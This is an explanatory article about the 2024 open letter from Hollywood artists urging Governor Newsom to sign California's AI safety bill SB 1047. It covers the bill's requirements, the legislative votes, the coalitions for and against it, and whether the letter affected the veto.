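# The Artists for Safe AI letter urging Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, and its effect

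## The bill on the governor's desk and Hollywood's earlier fight over AI

On 24 September 2024, more than 125 actors, directors, writers and musicians published Artists for Safe AI, an open letter asking California governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047. The bill would have required the developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage. Newsom vetoed the bill five days after the letter was published.

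That leaves the questions of whether the letter affected the veto and whether it changed anything afterwards. The answers can differ, but both depend on what was in the bill, who already supported or opposed it, and why people who make films and television had opinions about AI regulation.

### What SB 1047 required

The bill's full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Its author, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, aimed it at very few companies. The final text is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation. The bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that further trained such a model took on a developer's duties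 only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation. A start-up building a voice-cloning tool on a modest budget would have had no duties under the bill.

The bill covered only very large harms, which it called "critical harm" and defined in four parts. The first was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties. The second was cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The third was death or damage on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The fourth was other grave harms to public safety "of comparable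 severity". Developers were not answerable for a model that only repeated what an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. In the protocol, the company had to explain how it would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would order a shutdown. It then had to follow the protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, review it every year, publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the unredacted version on request.

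The shutdown duty covered only training runs and copies under the developer's own control. Companies that publish their model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, therefore didn't have to be able to shut down copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own computers.

Before releasing a model, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The company could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk. From 2026 an independent auditor would check compliance every year, a senior executive would sign an annual statement, and the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

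The bill did not put a number on how much risk was unreasonable. It required developers to take "reasonable care", and a court would have weighed, among other things, how a company's protocol compared with those of rivals with similarly powerful models. This would have let the rules keep pace with good practice, but companies would have had to guess how a judge would apply them. Critics complained that the language was vague.

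Under the bill's whistleblower protections, a developer could not stop employees from telling the attorney general or the state labor commissioner that the company was breaking the rules, or punish them for doing so. The protections also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, and they applied to warnings about any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the bill's other requirements to apply.

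The attorney general could sue to enforce the bill. The main fine was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model that had only just crossed the threshold, the maximum fines were about $10 million and $30 million. These fines applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, the attorney general could still ask a court to order the company to comply.

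The remaining provisions drew less attention. Operators of large computing clusters would have to identify customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's regulations. If the legislature provided funding, a consortium would plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

### From February to September

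The bill that reached Newsom was narrower than the one Wiener had introduced on 7 February. The spring version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, defined a covered model by computing power or comparable performance, with no minimum cost. By June, when the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee took it up, the bill had a $100 million cost minimum, but it would also have created a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers. Wiener dropped the office in August. He also removed a penalty for perjury and softened the legal standard, changes that the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) described as significant.

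The dates and votes below come from *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which the bill tracker FastDemocracy copied from the legislature's log.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
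| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |

Sources give three different counts for the Assembly vote. The roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) is the authoritative record, and it lists 48 ayes and 16 noes by name. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. That also totals 64 votes, so it probably puts one member on the wrong side. The Los Angeles Times printed 41–9. Forty-one is a bare majority in the 80-seat chamber, so the reporter may have seen the tally just as the bill reached a majority, while members were still voting. The office's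 next release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gave 29–9 for the final Senate vote, one aye fewer than the log.

None of these errors changes the outcome. The bill passed its first committees easily, but opposition grew. By the official count, one senator voted no in May and nine did in August, after ten rounds of amendments, several of them meant to placate critics.

The legislature sent SB 1047 to Newsom on 9 September. He had until 30 September to sign or veto it, as one of the bill's backers noted in Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024). If he did neither, it would become law without his signature.

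### Who wanted it signed and who did not

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs it, while the legislator who carries it is its author. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI; Encode Justice, a youth-led campaign group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy and corporate power. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund talked about safety testing and guardrails, while Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, talked about holding "Big Tech" to account for its "unchecked power", an argument that does not depend on whether AI could help someone make biological weapons.

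The support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, gave the bill scientific credibility. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth". Bengio argued that companies racing for market share will not deal with the largest risks on their own, so "we simply can't let them grade their own homework". Senator Scott Wiener pitched the bill as a light-touch measure that would write into law promises the biggest companies had already made. His office also cited a survey in which 70 percent of AI researchers said that AI research should give safety a higher priority. That is evidence of worry among researchers, but not of support for this particular bill.

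Elon Musk announced his support for the bill two days before the Assembly vote, calling the decision "a tough call", and the editorial board of the Los Angeles Times also supported it. The paper's news story listed the AI developer Anthropic as a supporter too, which slightly overstates the company's position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but his letter did not endorse the bill.

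Opponents of the bill included OpenAI, Meta and a good part of California's Democratic delegation in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. They argued mainly that the federal government should regulate AI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that a "patchwork of state laws" would hold back innovation and that national security required federal rules. In a letter to Newsom, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and six other Democratic members of Congress warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California. A business coalition went further in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), telling members of the Assembly that the bill was "broken at its core" and that no amendment could fix it.

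The threat to incorporate elsewhere was weak, since the bill would have applied to developers doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters. Withholding models from the state was a more serious possibility, and no one could rule it out in advance. Wiener said he would welcome a strong national law that overrode his own, but that passing one would be "an uphill fight". His bill already gave way to federal law wherever the two conflicted, so the disagreement was over what California should do while Congress did nothing. Both sides pointed to the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had made. Wiener cited them as evidence that the bill required little that was new, while the California Chamber of Commerce saw them as a step towards the national approach it preferred.

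Neither release from Wiener's office named a performer or an entertainment union among the bill's supporters. SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and other performers, wrote to Newsom in support of the bill before the artists' letter appeared, and its involvement with AI had different origins.

### The strike and the digital replica bills

SAG-AFTRA, which had about 160,000 members, was on strike against the film and television studios from 14 July to 9 November 2023. The 118-day strike was longer than any earlier actors' strike against the studios. Screenwriters had already walked out in May, and the two groups had not been on strike together since 1960.

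Much of the dispute was about money from streaming, but AI was also a sticking point. Actors feared that a studio would scan a performer once and then use the copy in place of the person. When the union announced the strike, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the studios had proposed to scan background actors, pay them for one day and keep the right to use their likenesses indefinitely. The studios' bargaining body denied this, saying that the proposal allowed use only in the film for which the studio had hired the actor and that any other use required fresh consent and more pay.

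The contract that ended the strike required studios to get performers' consent for digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a person's voice or likeness, and to pay for them. Members ratified it in December with about 78 percent of the vote. But a union contract binds only the employers who sign it, so performers on non-union jobs didn't have these protections. The heirs of dead performers also needed a remedy against anyone who used a replica, whether or not they had signed the contract.

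Two state bills aimed to close those gaps. AB 2602, by Assemblymember Ash Kalra, requires a performer's informed consent before an employer uses a digital replica, and Courthouse News reported that the performer must also have professional representation in the negotiation. Kalra said the strike negotiations informed the bill. Its terms resemble those of the 2023 contract, according to Engadget's *California passes landmark law requiring actors' permission for AI likenesses* (2024), but it also covers video games, commercials, audiobooks and non-union work. AB 1836, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, forbids commercial use of dead performers' replicas without their estates' consent.

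Newsom signed both at the union's headquarters in Los Angeles. SAG-AFTRA recorded him there with its president, Fran Drescher, and with Crabtree-Ireland. Some accounts date the signing to Monday 16 September, but the better evidence is for Tuesday the 17th. Manatt's *California Enacts a Suite of New AI and Digital Replica Laws*, a law firm's summary, gives that date. KFI AM 640's local report, *Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Hollywood Actors from AI* (2024), and ABC News' wire story, *California governor signs laws to protect actors against unauthorized use of AI*, both put it on Tuesday. The signing came eight days after Newsom received SB 1047 and exactly a week before the artists' letter.

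The three bills were separate measures. The two digital replica bills protect performers by governing agreements between a performer, or a performer's estate, and anyone who wants to use the performer's voice or face. SB 1047 did nothing specific for performers. It had no rules on consent, likeness or pay, and an actor whose voice a studio had cloned could not have used it. The digest at the front of the enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, mentions "deepfakes" only when describing a study that existing law already required. The bill's closest connection to organised labour was that unions were among the groups that could sit on the CalCompute consortium.

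Kalra and Bauer-Kahan both voted for SB 1047 on 28 August. Actors could have had many reasons to want Newsom to sign it, but the bill did not protect them from digital doubles, and Newsom had just signed the bills that did.

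## How the letter came about, who signed it and what it said

During the three weeks Newsom had to decide on SB 1047, the bill's supporters sent him letters. An early one, published on 9 September, the day the bill reached him, came from around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) highlighted three signatories: Hinton, who used to work at Google; Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people; and Rob Keele, the head of legal at Musk's AI company, xAI. The employees wrote that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to get biological weapons or to attack critical infrastructure. They also thought it feasible for companies to test for these dangers and take reasonable precautions.

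A group of academics, including the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, had endorsed the bill the week before, while admitting that it did not address every risk. Supporters with no technical background could now point to people who had built the models, as the artists later did.

### The union's letter

On 10 September SAG-AFTRA asked its members on X to support the bill. The next day the news site The Verge published three letters to Newsom with its story *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). One was from the union. The others were from the National Organization for Women (NOW), which has about 500,000 members, and Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women. Garrison Lovely, who wrote this story and The Verge's later one about the artists' letter, favoured the bill, which is a reason for some care with his descriptions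 of people's motives. But he linked to the letters, so readers could check his quotations.

SAG-AFTRA wrote in its letter that the bill would make developers test for and guard against disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or the development of biological weapons. The union also described different harms from its own experience of AI. People had made pornographic deepfakes of its members without their consent and had stolen their likenesses. The union concluded that policymakers had a duty to protect "our members and the public", and called SB 1047 "a measured first step".

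This argument has a gap, because SB 1047 dealt with neither problem. An actor whose face someone has put into a pornographic video has good reason to doubt that AI companies will prevent abuse unless they are forced to. But that experience is not evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so the union had to rely on other people's expertise for that.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story* that the union's letter read as if SAG-AFTRA would back almost any bill against AI, however unrelated to its worries about copied voices and lost jobs. He thought the later artists' letter showed more interest in the largest risks. This is a little harsh on the union, which did describe the catastrophes the bill was about, but he was right that copied voices and lost jobs were the harms it knew first-hand.

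SB 1047 was the first AI bill SAG-AFTRA had backed that did not directly concern its industry, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*. The union's 2024 list of legislation included 18 other federal and state AI bills, mostly on digital replicas, deepfakes and copyright.

The women's group NOW had also campaigned against deepfakes. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold Big Tech accountable. In her letter, she argued that the dangers experts warned about would disproportionately affect vulnerable groups, including women. She also reminded Newsom that his record on issues such as reproductive rights and equal pay was one reason women kept voting for him. Fund Her, the other women's group, warned of a race to build "the first independent thinking AI", after which it would be too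 late for safeguards. Both groups compared AI with social media, which they thought governments had left unregulated for too long.

### Videos and posts

Before the artists' letter came out, at least 11 SAG-AFTRA members had posted in support of the bill, including Mark Ruffalo, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Alyssa Milano, Piper Perabo and Sean Astin. In a video, the comedian Adam Conover called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing". He still wanted Newsom to sign, because he thought the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks and doing too little about them.

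The bill's sponsors encouraged this. About two weeks before Newsom's deadline, they used their campaign page *Help spread the word!* to ask "creators and influencers" to record short videos, even just thirty seconds long, and to tell other influencers about the campaign. They offered talking points, a draft script and feedback on the finished video. Not all the posts were spontaneous, but nothing links a particular actor's video to a script from the sponsors, and an AI safety group is unlikely to have written Conover's mockery of the robot uprising.

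### The signatories

The artists' letter came out on Tuesday 24 September, six days before the deadline. The first reports, including the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom…* (2024), gave the number of signatories as more than 125. Five days later, on the day of the veto, the three sponsors claimed the support of "180+ artists (primarily from Hollywood)" in their joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They did not explain the higher number. More people may have signed by then, or the sponsors may have added artists who supported the bill in other ways, so "more than 125" is the safer count for the letter itself.

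Many of the signatories were actors, including Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill, Pedro Pascal, Mahershala Ali, Jessica Chastain, Alec Baldwin, Connie Britton and Ron Perlman, as well as Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt. The directors, writers and producers included J.J. Abrams, Ava DuVernay, Shonda Rhimes, Judd Apatow and Adam McKay. The songwriter Diane Warren was the best-known signatory from music.

Many of the signatories belonged to SAG-AFTRA. They included its president, Drescher; its chief negotiator, Crabtree-Ireland; its secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher; and 12 members of its national board, among them Astin and Rosie O'Donnell. The artists' letter was separate from the union's formal endorsement of the bill, which SAG-AFTRA had given in its own letter two weeks earlier.

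Neither letter measures opinion among performers. Even if all 125 signers had belonged to the union, they would have been less than 0.1% of its members.

The Verge called the letter the first organised celebrity effort to regulate AI for reasons beyond the entertainment industry's own interests. Jason George, a *Grey's Anatomy* actor and member of the union's board, attributed the interest to the 2023 strike, during which he was a negotiator. He said performers were "the canaries in the coal mine" and had learned early how much AI was going to change. He compared Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about AI's risks, with the physicist in the film *Oppenheimer*.

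The name Artists for Safe AI comes from the address of the letter's website, which has the numeral 4 in place of "for". Reporters at the time called it an open letter or "the Hollywood letter", and the sponsors listed "artists" among their supporters without naming any organisation. The name is a convenient label, but there is no sign of a standing group behind the letter.

### What the artists wrote

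The artists first acknowledged that Newsom had just helped Hollywood, writing that they were "genuinely grateful" for the two digital replica bills he had signed a week earlier. A person in touch with the celebrity supporters told The Verge that some privately felt Newsom had "played them". They suspected he had signed the replica bills with such fanfare to make people think he had dealt with AI, and that he would then veto "the big one". The same person said others trusted him to do the right thing.

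After the thanks, the artists made their central claim, that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone". This description of the bill was accurate, and it also answered the suspicion that actors were asking for another measure to protect their jobs. The union had relied on its members' experience to explain its interest in the bill. The artists gave up that explanation, so they had to say why anyone should listen to them about catastrophic harm.

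The artists cited the AI companies' own employees in support of the bill. They wrote that the worst dangers of AI were no longer "the stuff of science fiction" and pointed to the employees' statement of 9 September. In the passage Deadline printed, they said SB 1047 would put in place "the safeguards these industry insiders are asking for". That was a fair summary, since the employees had asked for testing and reasonable safeguards, and the bill required both.

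The artists' description of the bill's opponents was less well founded. They wrote that "billionaire opponents" dismissed these concerns as fantastical, while many leading engineers, academics and policymakers "warn otherwise". Some opponents were very rich, but so was Musk, who supported the bill. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, and several Democratic members of Congress also opposed it. Experts were also divided. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, opposed the bill, as did Yann LeCun, who is often named with Hinton and Bengio as a founder of modern AI. The Verge at first listed LeCun among the supporters and later published a correction.

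The wider campaign also attacked billionaires. McKay said in a statement that he wanted Newsom to show he "won't cave to Big Tech". When reports suggested that the governor was hesitating, Ruffalo accused him of being ready to "bow to the billionaires". The Daily Dot covered the remark the day after the letter came out.

The artists next wrote that the bill had passed both houses with "overwhelming majorities" and that 77 percent of Californians approved of it, and asked, "Why would the Governor not sign it into law?" The votes in August had been about three to one in favour, so the first claim was reasonable. The 77 percent figure, which the sponsors also used, was at the high end of the polling. Astral Codex Ten reported a poll, worded jointly by supporters and opponents, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25.

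The signatories then appealed to Newsom personally, telling him that most of them lived in California and adding, "We are your supporters. We voted for you." Several had helped him in earlier campaigns. They wanted to go on believing that he would stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants". They made no explicit threat, but they clearly suggested that their good opinion of him depended on his decision. NOW had made nearly the same point about women's votes.

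The artists did not want to sound opposed to technology, and near the end of the letter they wrote of the "dazzling potential of AI to be used for good". They asked only for realism about the risks. MLex's *California AI safety bill should be signed, actors, filmmakers, music artists tell governor* (2024) quoted the closing lines, in which the artists urged Newsom to make California an example for the rest of the country and the world. Gordon-Levitt took the same tone in his own statement, proposing that Silicon Valley replace "Move fast and break things" with moving as fast as possible while being careful not to break anything.

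That afternoon Astin, best known for *The Lord of the Rings*, published a separate letter he had just sent to Newsom. It was more detailed than the group's and mentioned his recent master's degree in public administration. California had passed more than 40 AI bills that year, so Newsom could reasonably have asked why he needed to sign another. Astin wrote that SB 1047 was the only one that sought to regulate "the largest of the large language models" and the computer clusters that giant technology companies use. This was a better argument for the bill than anything about billionaires, because Newsom could see from it what would be missing if he vetoed the bill.

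### Who wrote it and who organised it

Accounts differ on where the artists' letter came from. A person in contact with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signatories had written it, and Lovely presented this as a sign of "genuine enthusiasm". Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a critic of the bill, wrote that Encode Justice had "recruited more than one hundred members" of SAG-AFTRA to the cause. He made this claim in "What Comes After SB 1047?", a post that Astral Codex Ten quoted at length. He also doubted how much the actors knew about catastrophic risk.

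Both can be true, since a signatory could have drafted the letter while Encode Justice gathered the 125 signatures.

There is good evidence that Encode Justice helped organise the actors' support. The Stanford Daily's *Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill* (2024), which drew on an interview with the group's founder, Sneha Revanur, reported that the group had "helped coordinate much of Hollywood's support" and that this had led to the letter. Revanur had reason to claim credit and Ball had reason to make the actors' support look manufactured, but they agree that Encode Justice did the organising. The sponsors' press release on the veto is also consistent with this, as it offered journalists interviews with Ruffalo, Astin, George, Joely Fisher and another board member, Frances Fisher, through a contact at the Center for AI Safety.

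The claim about authorship comes from a single anonymous source, who was sympathetic to the signatories and did not say which of them wrote the letter. After the veto, Ruffalo repeated parts of the letter almost word for word in the TIME article *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*, including the phrase "overwhelming majorities", the 77 percent figure and the question of why the governor would refuse to sign. He may have helped write the letter or borrowed from it later, or both texts may have drawn on the campaign's talking points.

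The Verge's source said that many of the recruited celebrities had read the whole bill and had their own opinions on particular provisions. Gordon-Levitt, according to Astral Codex Ten, was a long-time supporter of effective altruism, a movement that has taken a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. He is also married to Tasha McCauley, who as a member of OpenAI's board voted in November 2023 to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman.

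## Whether the letter could have changed the governor's decision

Newsom had already voiced concerns about SB 1047 a week before the artists published their letter, in a 17 September interview with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, at the company's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco. According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024), he feared the bill would discourage AI development and said of the industry, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He also wanted to separate the demonstrable risks of AI from the hypothetical ones, which was a bad sign for a bill about disasters that had not yet happened.

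Newsom still sounded undecided. "I'm processing that," he said of the possible effect on open-source developers, in a San Francisco Chronicle story that Government Technology ran as *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*. Backstage, he had only watched as two AI experts argued for and against the bill, going back and forth between "absolutely" and "absolutely not", by his own account in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

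He also told the paper that a decision like this one "depends on who the last person on the call was". The remark cannot have been a response to the artists, because the Los Angeles Times printed it on the day their letter came out and dated it to the week before. The paper's article after the veto dates it only to "days before", which makes it sound like a comment on the campaign's final push. On the day the letter came out, the governor's spokesperson, Izzy Gardon, told the paper only that the office didn't usually comment on pending bills and would judge this one on its merits.

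### What the betting markets showed

People who bet on the outcome took Dreamforce as bad news for the bill. On Polymarket, a real-money betting site, the chance of SB 1047 becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent that day, according to the newsletter TheZvi. At one point before the decision, users of Manifold's play-money market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a signature a 17 percent chance, a veto 77 percent, and no action 6 percent. The bill would also have become law if Newsom did nothing, so its total chance was 23 percent.

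Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the bill's chance was 33 percent on the day before the veto. It may therefore have risen by about 13 points since Dreamforce, and the letter came out between those two dates.

Not all of that rise can be credited to the artists. Alexander did not say which market he was quoting, so part of the rise may be a difference between two sites. Other supporters of the bill were also campaigning during those days. A fair test would compare prices in one market just before and just after the letter came out on 24 September, and these figures are too far apart in time for that. The markets were also small. Struct, a site that tracks them, counted only 519 traders in the Polymarket contract. Dean Ball, the critic of the bill who doubted the actors' expertise, thought the traders were wrong and that the veto had been obvious since Dreamforce.

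### Friends and donors

Newsom had reason to pay attention to some of the signatories. Hamill, Milano, Rhimes, Abrams and Ruffalo supported him in the 2021 recall election, and Abrams then gave $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. Fonda had fought oil drilling alongside him, and he had inducted DuVernay into the California Hall of Fame, as The Verge noted.

The bill's opponents had ties of the same kind, with more money behind them. Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor, gave $200,000 to fight the recall and helped organise technology companies against it, according to Astral Codex Ten. That is about six times what Abrams gave, though to a different campaign. The Los Angeles Times counted more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who had each given over $100,000 to fight the recall, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who could equally be counted as part of Hollywood. A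 donation to Newsom does not show that the donor wanted a veto, so these sums are better evidence of his closeness to the industry than of the opposition's funding.

Conway's opposition is better documented. He reportedly lobbied hard to kill the bill and seemed to threaten Wiener's career over it, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece critical of Newsom. Conway owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French AI company Mistral, but Alexander said he did not fully understand why Conway cared so much. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the campaign against the bill, hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist.

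If the last person to call the governor really influenced his decision, being able to phone him mattered more than an open letter. Someone like Abrams could presumably have called him, but no account of the decision mentions a call from a signatory.

### Votes and polls

The artists reminded Newsom that they had voted for him, but they had little power to hurt him in an election. He was in his second term and could not run for governor again. Many of the signatories were vocal Democrats, who were unlikely to help elect a Republican because of one veto. Angering them could have hurt him in a future Democratic presidential primary, where famous supporters and donors are useful, but so could angering technology investors.

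Polls suggested that many more people agreed with the artists. The most careful one came from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a polling group that favoured the bill. Opponents had called its earlier questions biased, so it worked with Ball on neutral wording and put the arguments for and against in random order. TheZvi gave the results of both AIPI polls, Fortune (2024) reported the YouGov one, and an opinion piece in The Guardian described the August poll.

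| Poll | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI's previous poll | Californians | Support for SB 1047, in AIPI's own wording | 59% for, 20% against |
| AIPI with Ball, September 2024 | Californians | Support for SB 1047, in the joint wording | 62% for, 25% against |
| The same poll | Californians | Which side they agreed with more | 54% supporters, 28% opponents |
| YouGov, September 2024 | Voters nationally | Support for SB 1047 | Nearly 80% for |
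| August 2024 | California voters | Support for the bill's core provisions | At least 80% for |

The new wording hardly changed AIPI's result, which is good evidence that most Californians liked the bill after hearing it described. In the joint poll, 68 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans supported it. The artists' figure of 77 percent is harder to rely on. The Guardian piece counted six statewide polls that gave arguments for and against the bill and found majority support, but groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted all of them. Opponents also had a poll, which Alexander mocked for asking little more than whether people wanted a horrible bill that would devastate innovation.

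Supporting a bill in a poll is very different from choosing a candidate because of it. Most respondents had probably thought little about SB 1047 before the pollster described it, and TheZvi, which supported the bill, conceded that voters did not much care about the issue. The veto would have lost Newsom a vote only if a supporter of the bill heard about it, remembered it when he next ran for office, and cared about it more than everything else he had done. Support from both parties may even have weakened the electoral threat, since neither party was campaigning on the issue.

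Newsom may still have been wary of the bill's popularity. He announced the veto on a Sunday, and Ball suspected he had timed it to coincide with a San Francisco 49ers game, when few people would be paying attention. If that guess is right, Newsom tried to manage public opinion but did not treat it as a reason to sign.

### A counterweight to Silicon Valley

A more realistic hope was that Hollywood's support would make it easier for Newsom to defy the technology industry, as he had done before. That year he signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children, despite opposition from two trade groups, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. In 2022 he had signed a children's privacy law that NetChoice then sued to block.

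SB 1047 was a harder case because Newsom saw it as a threat to California's economic lead. The state budget depends heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and so on the fortunes of the technology industry. The artists could praise or embarrass Newsom, but they could not make up for lost tax revenue. The NVCA, the national trade association for venture capital, had asked him for a veto on 12 September in a letter on behalf of hundreds of firms and the companies they invest in (NVCA 2024). In Politico's account of the veto, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte 2024), Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, called Newsom "quite risk-averse" and thought him unlikely to sign against such organised local opposition.

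The Teamsters union also failed to persuade Newsom, on a more conventional labour issue. It wanted heavy self-driving trucks to have a human operator, but he vetoed its bill in 2023 and released his veto of a second attempt in 2024, the day before he rejected SB 1047. If a powerful union could not persuade him with jobs at stake, it is hard to see why actors would have succeeded on a subject further from their own work. Musk, the richest supporter of SB 1047, was little help either, because he and Newsom had fallen out over politics and deepfakes.

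Opposition within Newsom's own party further reduced the letter's chances. The artists could tell him that Democrats wanted the bill, but some of California's best-known Democrats were telling him the opposite. Pelosi was close to Newsom, and according to the Guardian piece, her public statement against the bill "probably" doomed it. Lofgren wrote to Newsom and to the Speaker of the Assembly, and lobbied state legislators before a key vote. White and Korte reported that many people saw Pelosi's intervention as an attempt to weaken Wiener, who was interested in her seat in Congress and might run against her daughter Christine for it. Whatever Pelosi's motive, Newsom could veto the bill without breaking with his party's leaders.

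### Press attention

The Los Angeles Times reported on the letter the day it came out, and Government Technology, whose readers include state officials, reprinted the story. The Daily Dot covered the letter a day later in *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* (2024). When Newsom vetoed the bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* quoted the letter's appeal to him. It presented the letter alongside an AI-generated rock song that Chamber of Progress had released against the bill, with the lyric "veto the chains that hold us down".

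Newsom already knew that the public was watching. At Dreamforce he had complained that SB 1047 had "created its own weather system", and that many people had feelings about it whether or not they had read it. More attention from people without technical expertise could have reinforced that impression. Coverage of the letter probably made it harder to veto the bill quietly, but it gave him no new information about the bill.

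### Whether the replica bills were meant to placate Hollywood

According to The Verge's anonymous source, some of the celebrities suspected that Newsom had signed the digital replica bills as "intentional misdirection" before a veto of SB 1047. If so, he had taken Hollywood's reaction into account before the artists wrote to him.

Statements from Newsom's office lend this some support. On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California (2024) listed protection of performers' likenesses among his recent achievements on AI. His spokesperson Bob Salladay did the same when Politico asked about the veto. Alexander made a similar accusation, calling the other AI bills Newsom signed that month a counterbalance to make him look strong on AI.

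The history of the replica bills, however, suggests that Newsom had strong reasons to sign AB 2602 whatever he meant to do about SB 1047. Kalra had introduced an earlier version in 2023 and brought it back in February 2024, according to the Office of Assemblymember Ash Kalra (2024). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill, and Newsom had ties to organised labour. The California Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition. OPB's *A bill to protect performers from unauthorized AI heads to California governor* (2024) reported that both parties voted for it overwhelmingly and that the studios' trade association was neutral. It reached Newsom on 9 September, the same day as SB 1047, according to FastDemocracy's *AB 2602*.

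The fanfare over the smaller AI bills is easier to explain as politics than as an attempt to distract actors from SB 1047. On the morning of 17 September Newsom posted a video with Drescher, and at Dreamforce he called the AI bills he had signed that day "surgical", in contrast to SB 1047. He clearly wanted credit for the smaller bills. If he had also wanted to distract actors from the larger one, he probably would not have announced his doubts about it the same day. The artists were not distracted in any case, since they thanked him and still asked him to sign SB 1047.

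### The veto message

Newsom explained his veto to the state senate on 29 September in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill took no account of how people used a model. Large systems would face strict standards even for "the most basic functions", and its standards did not depend on whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

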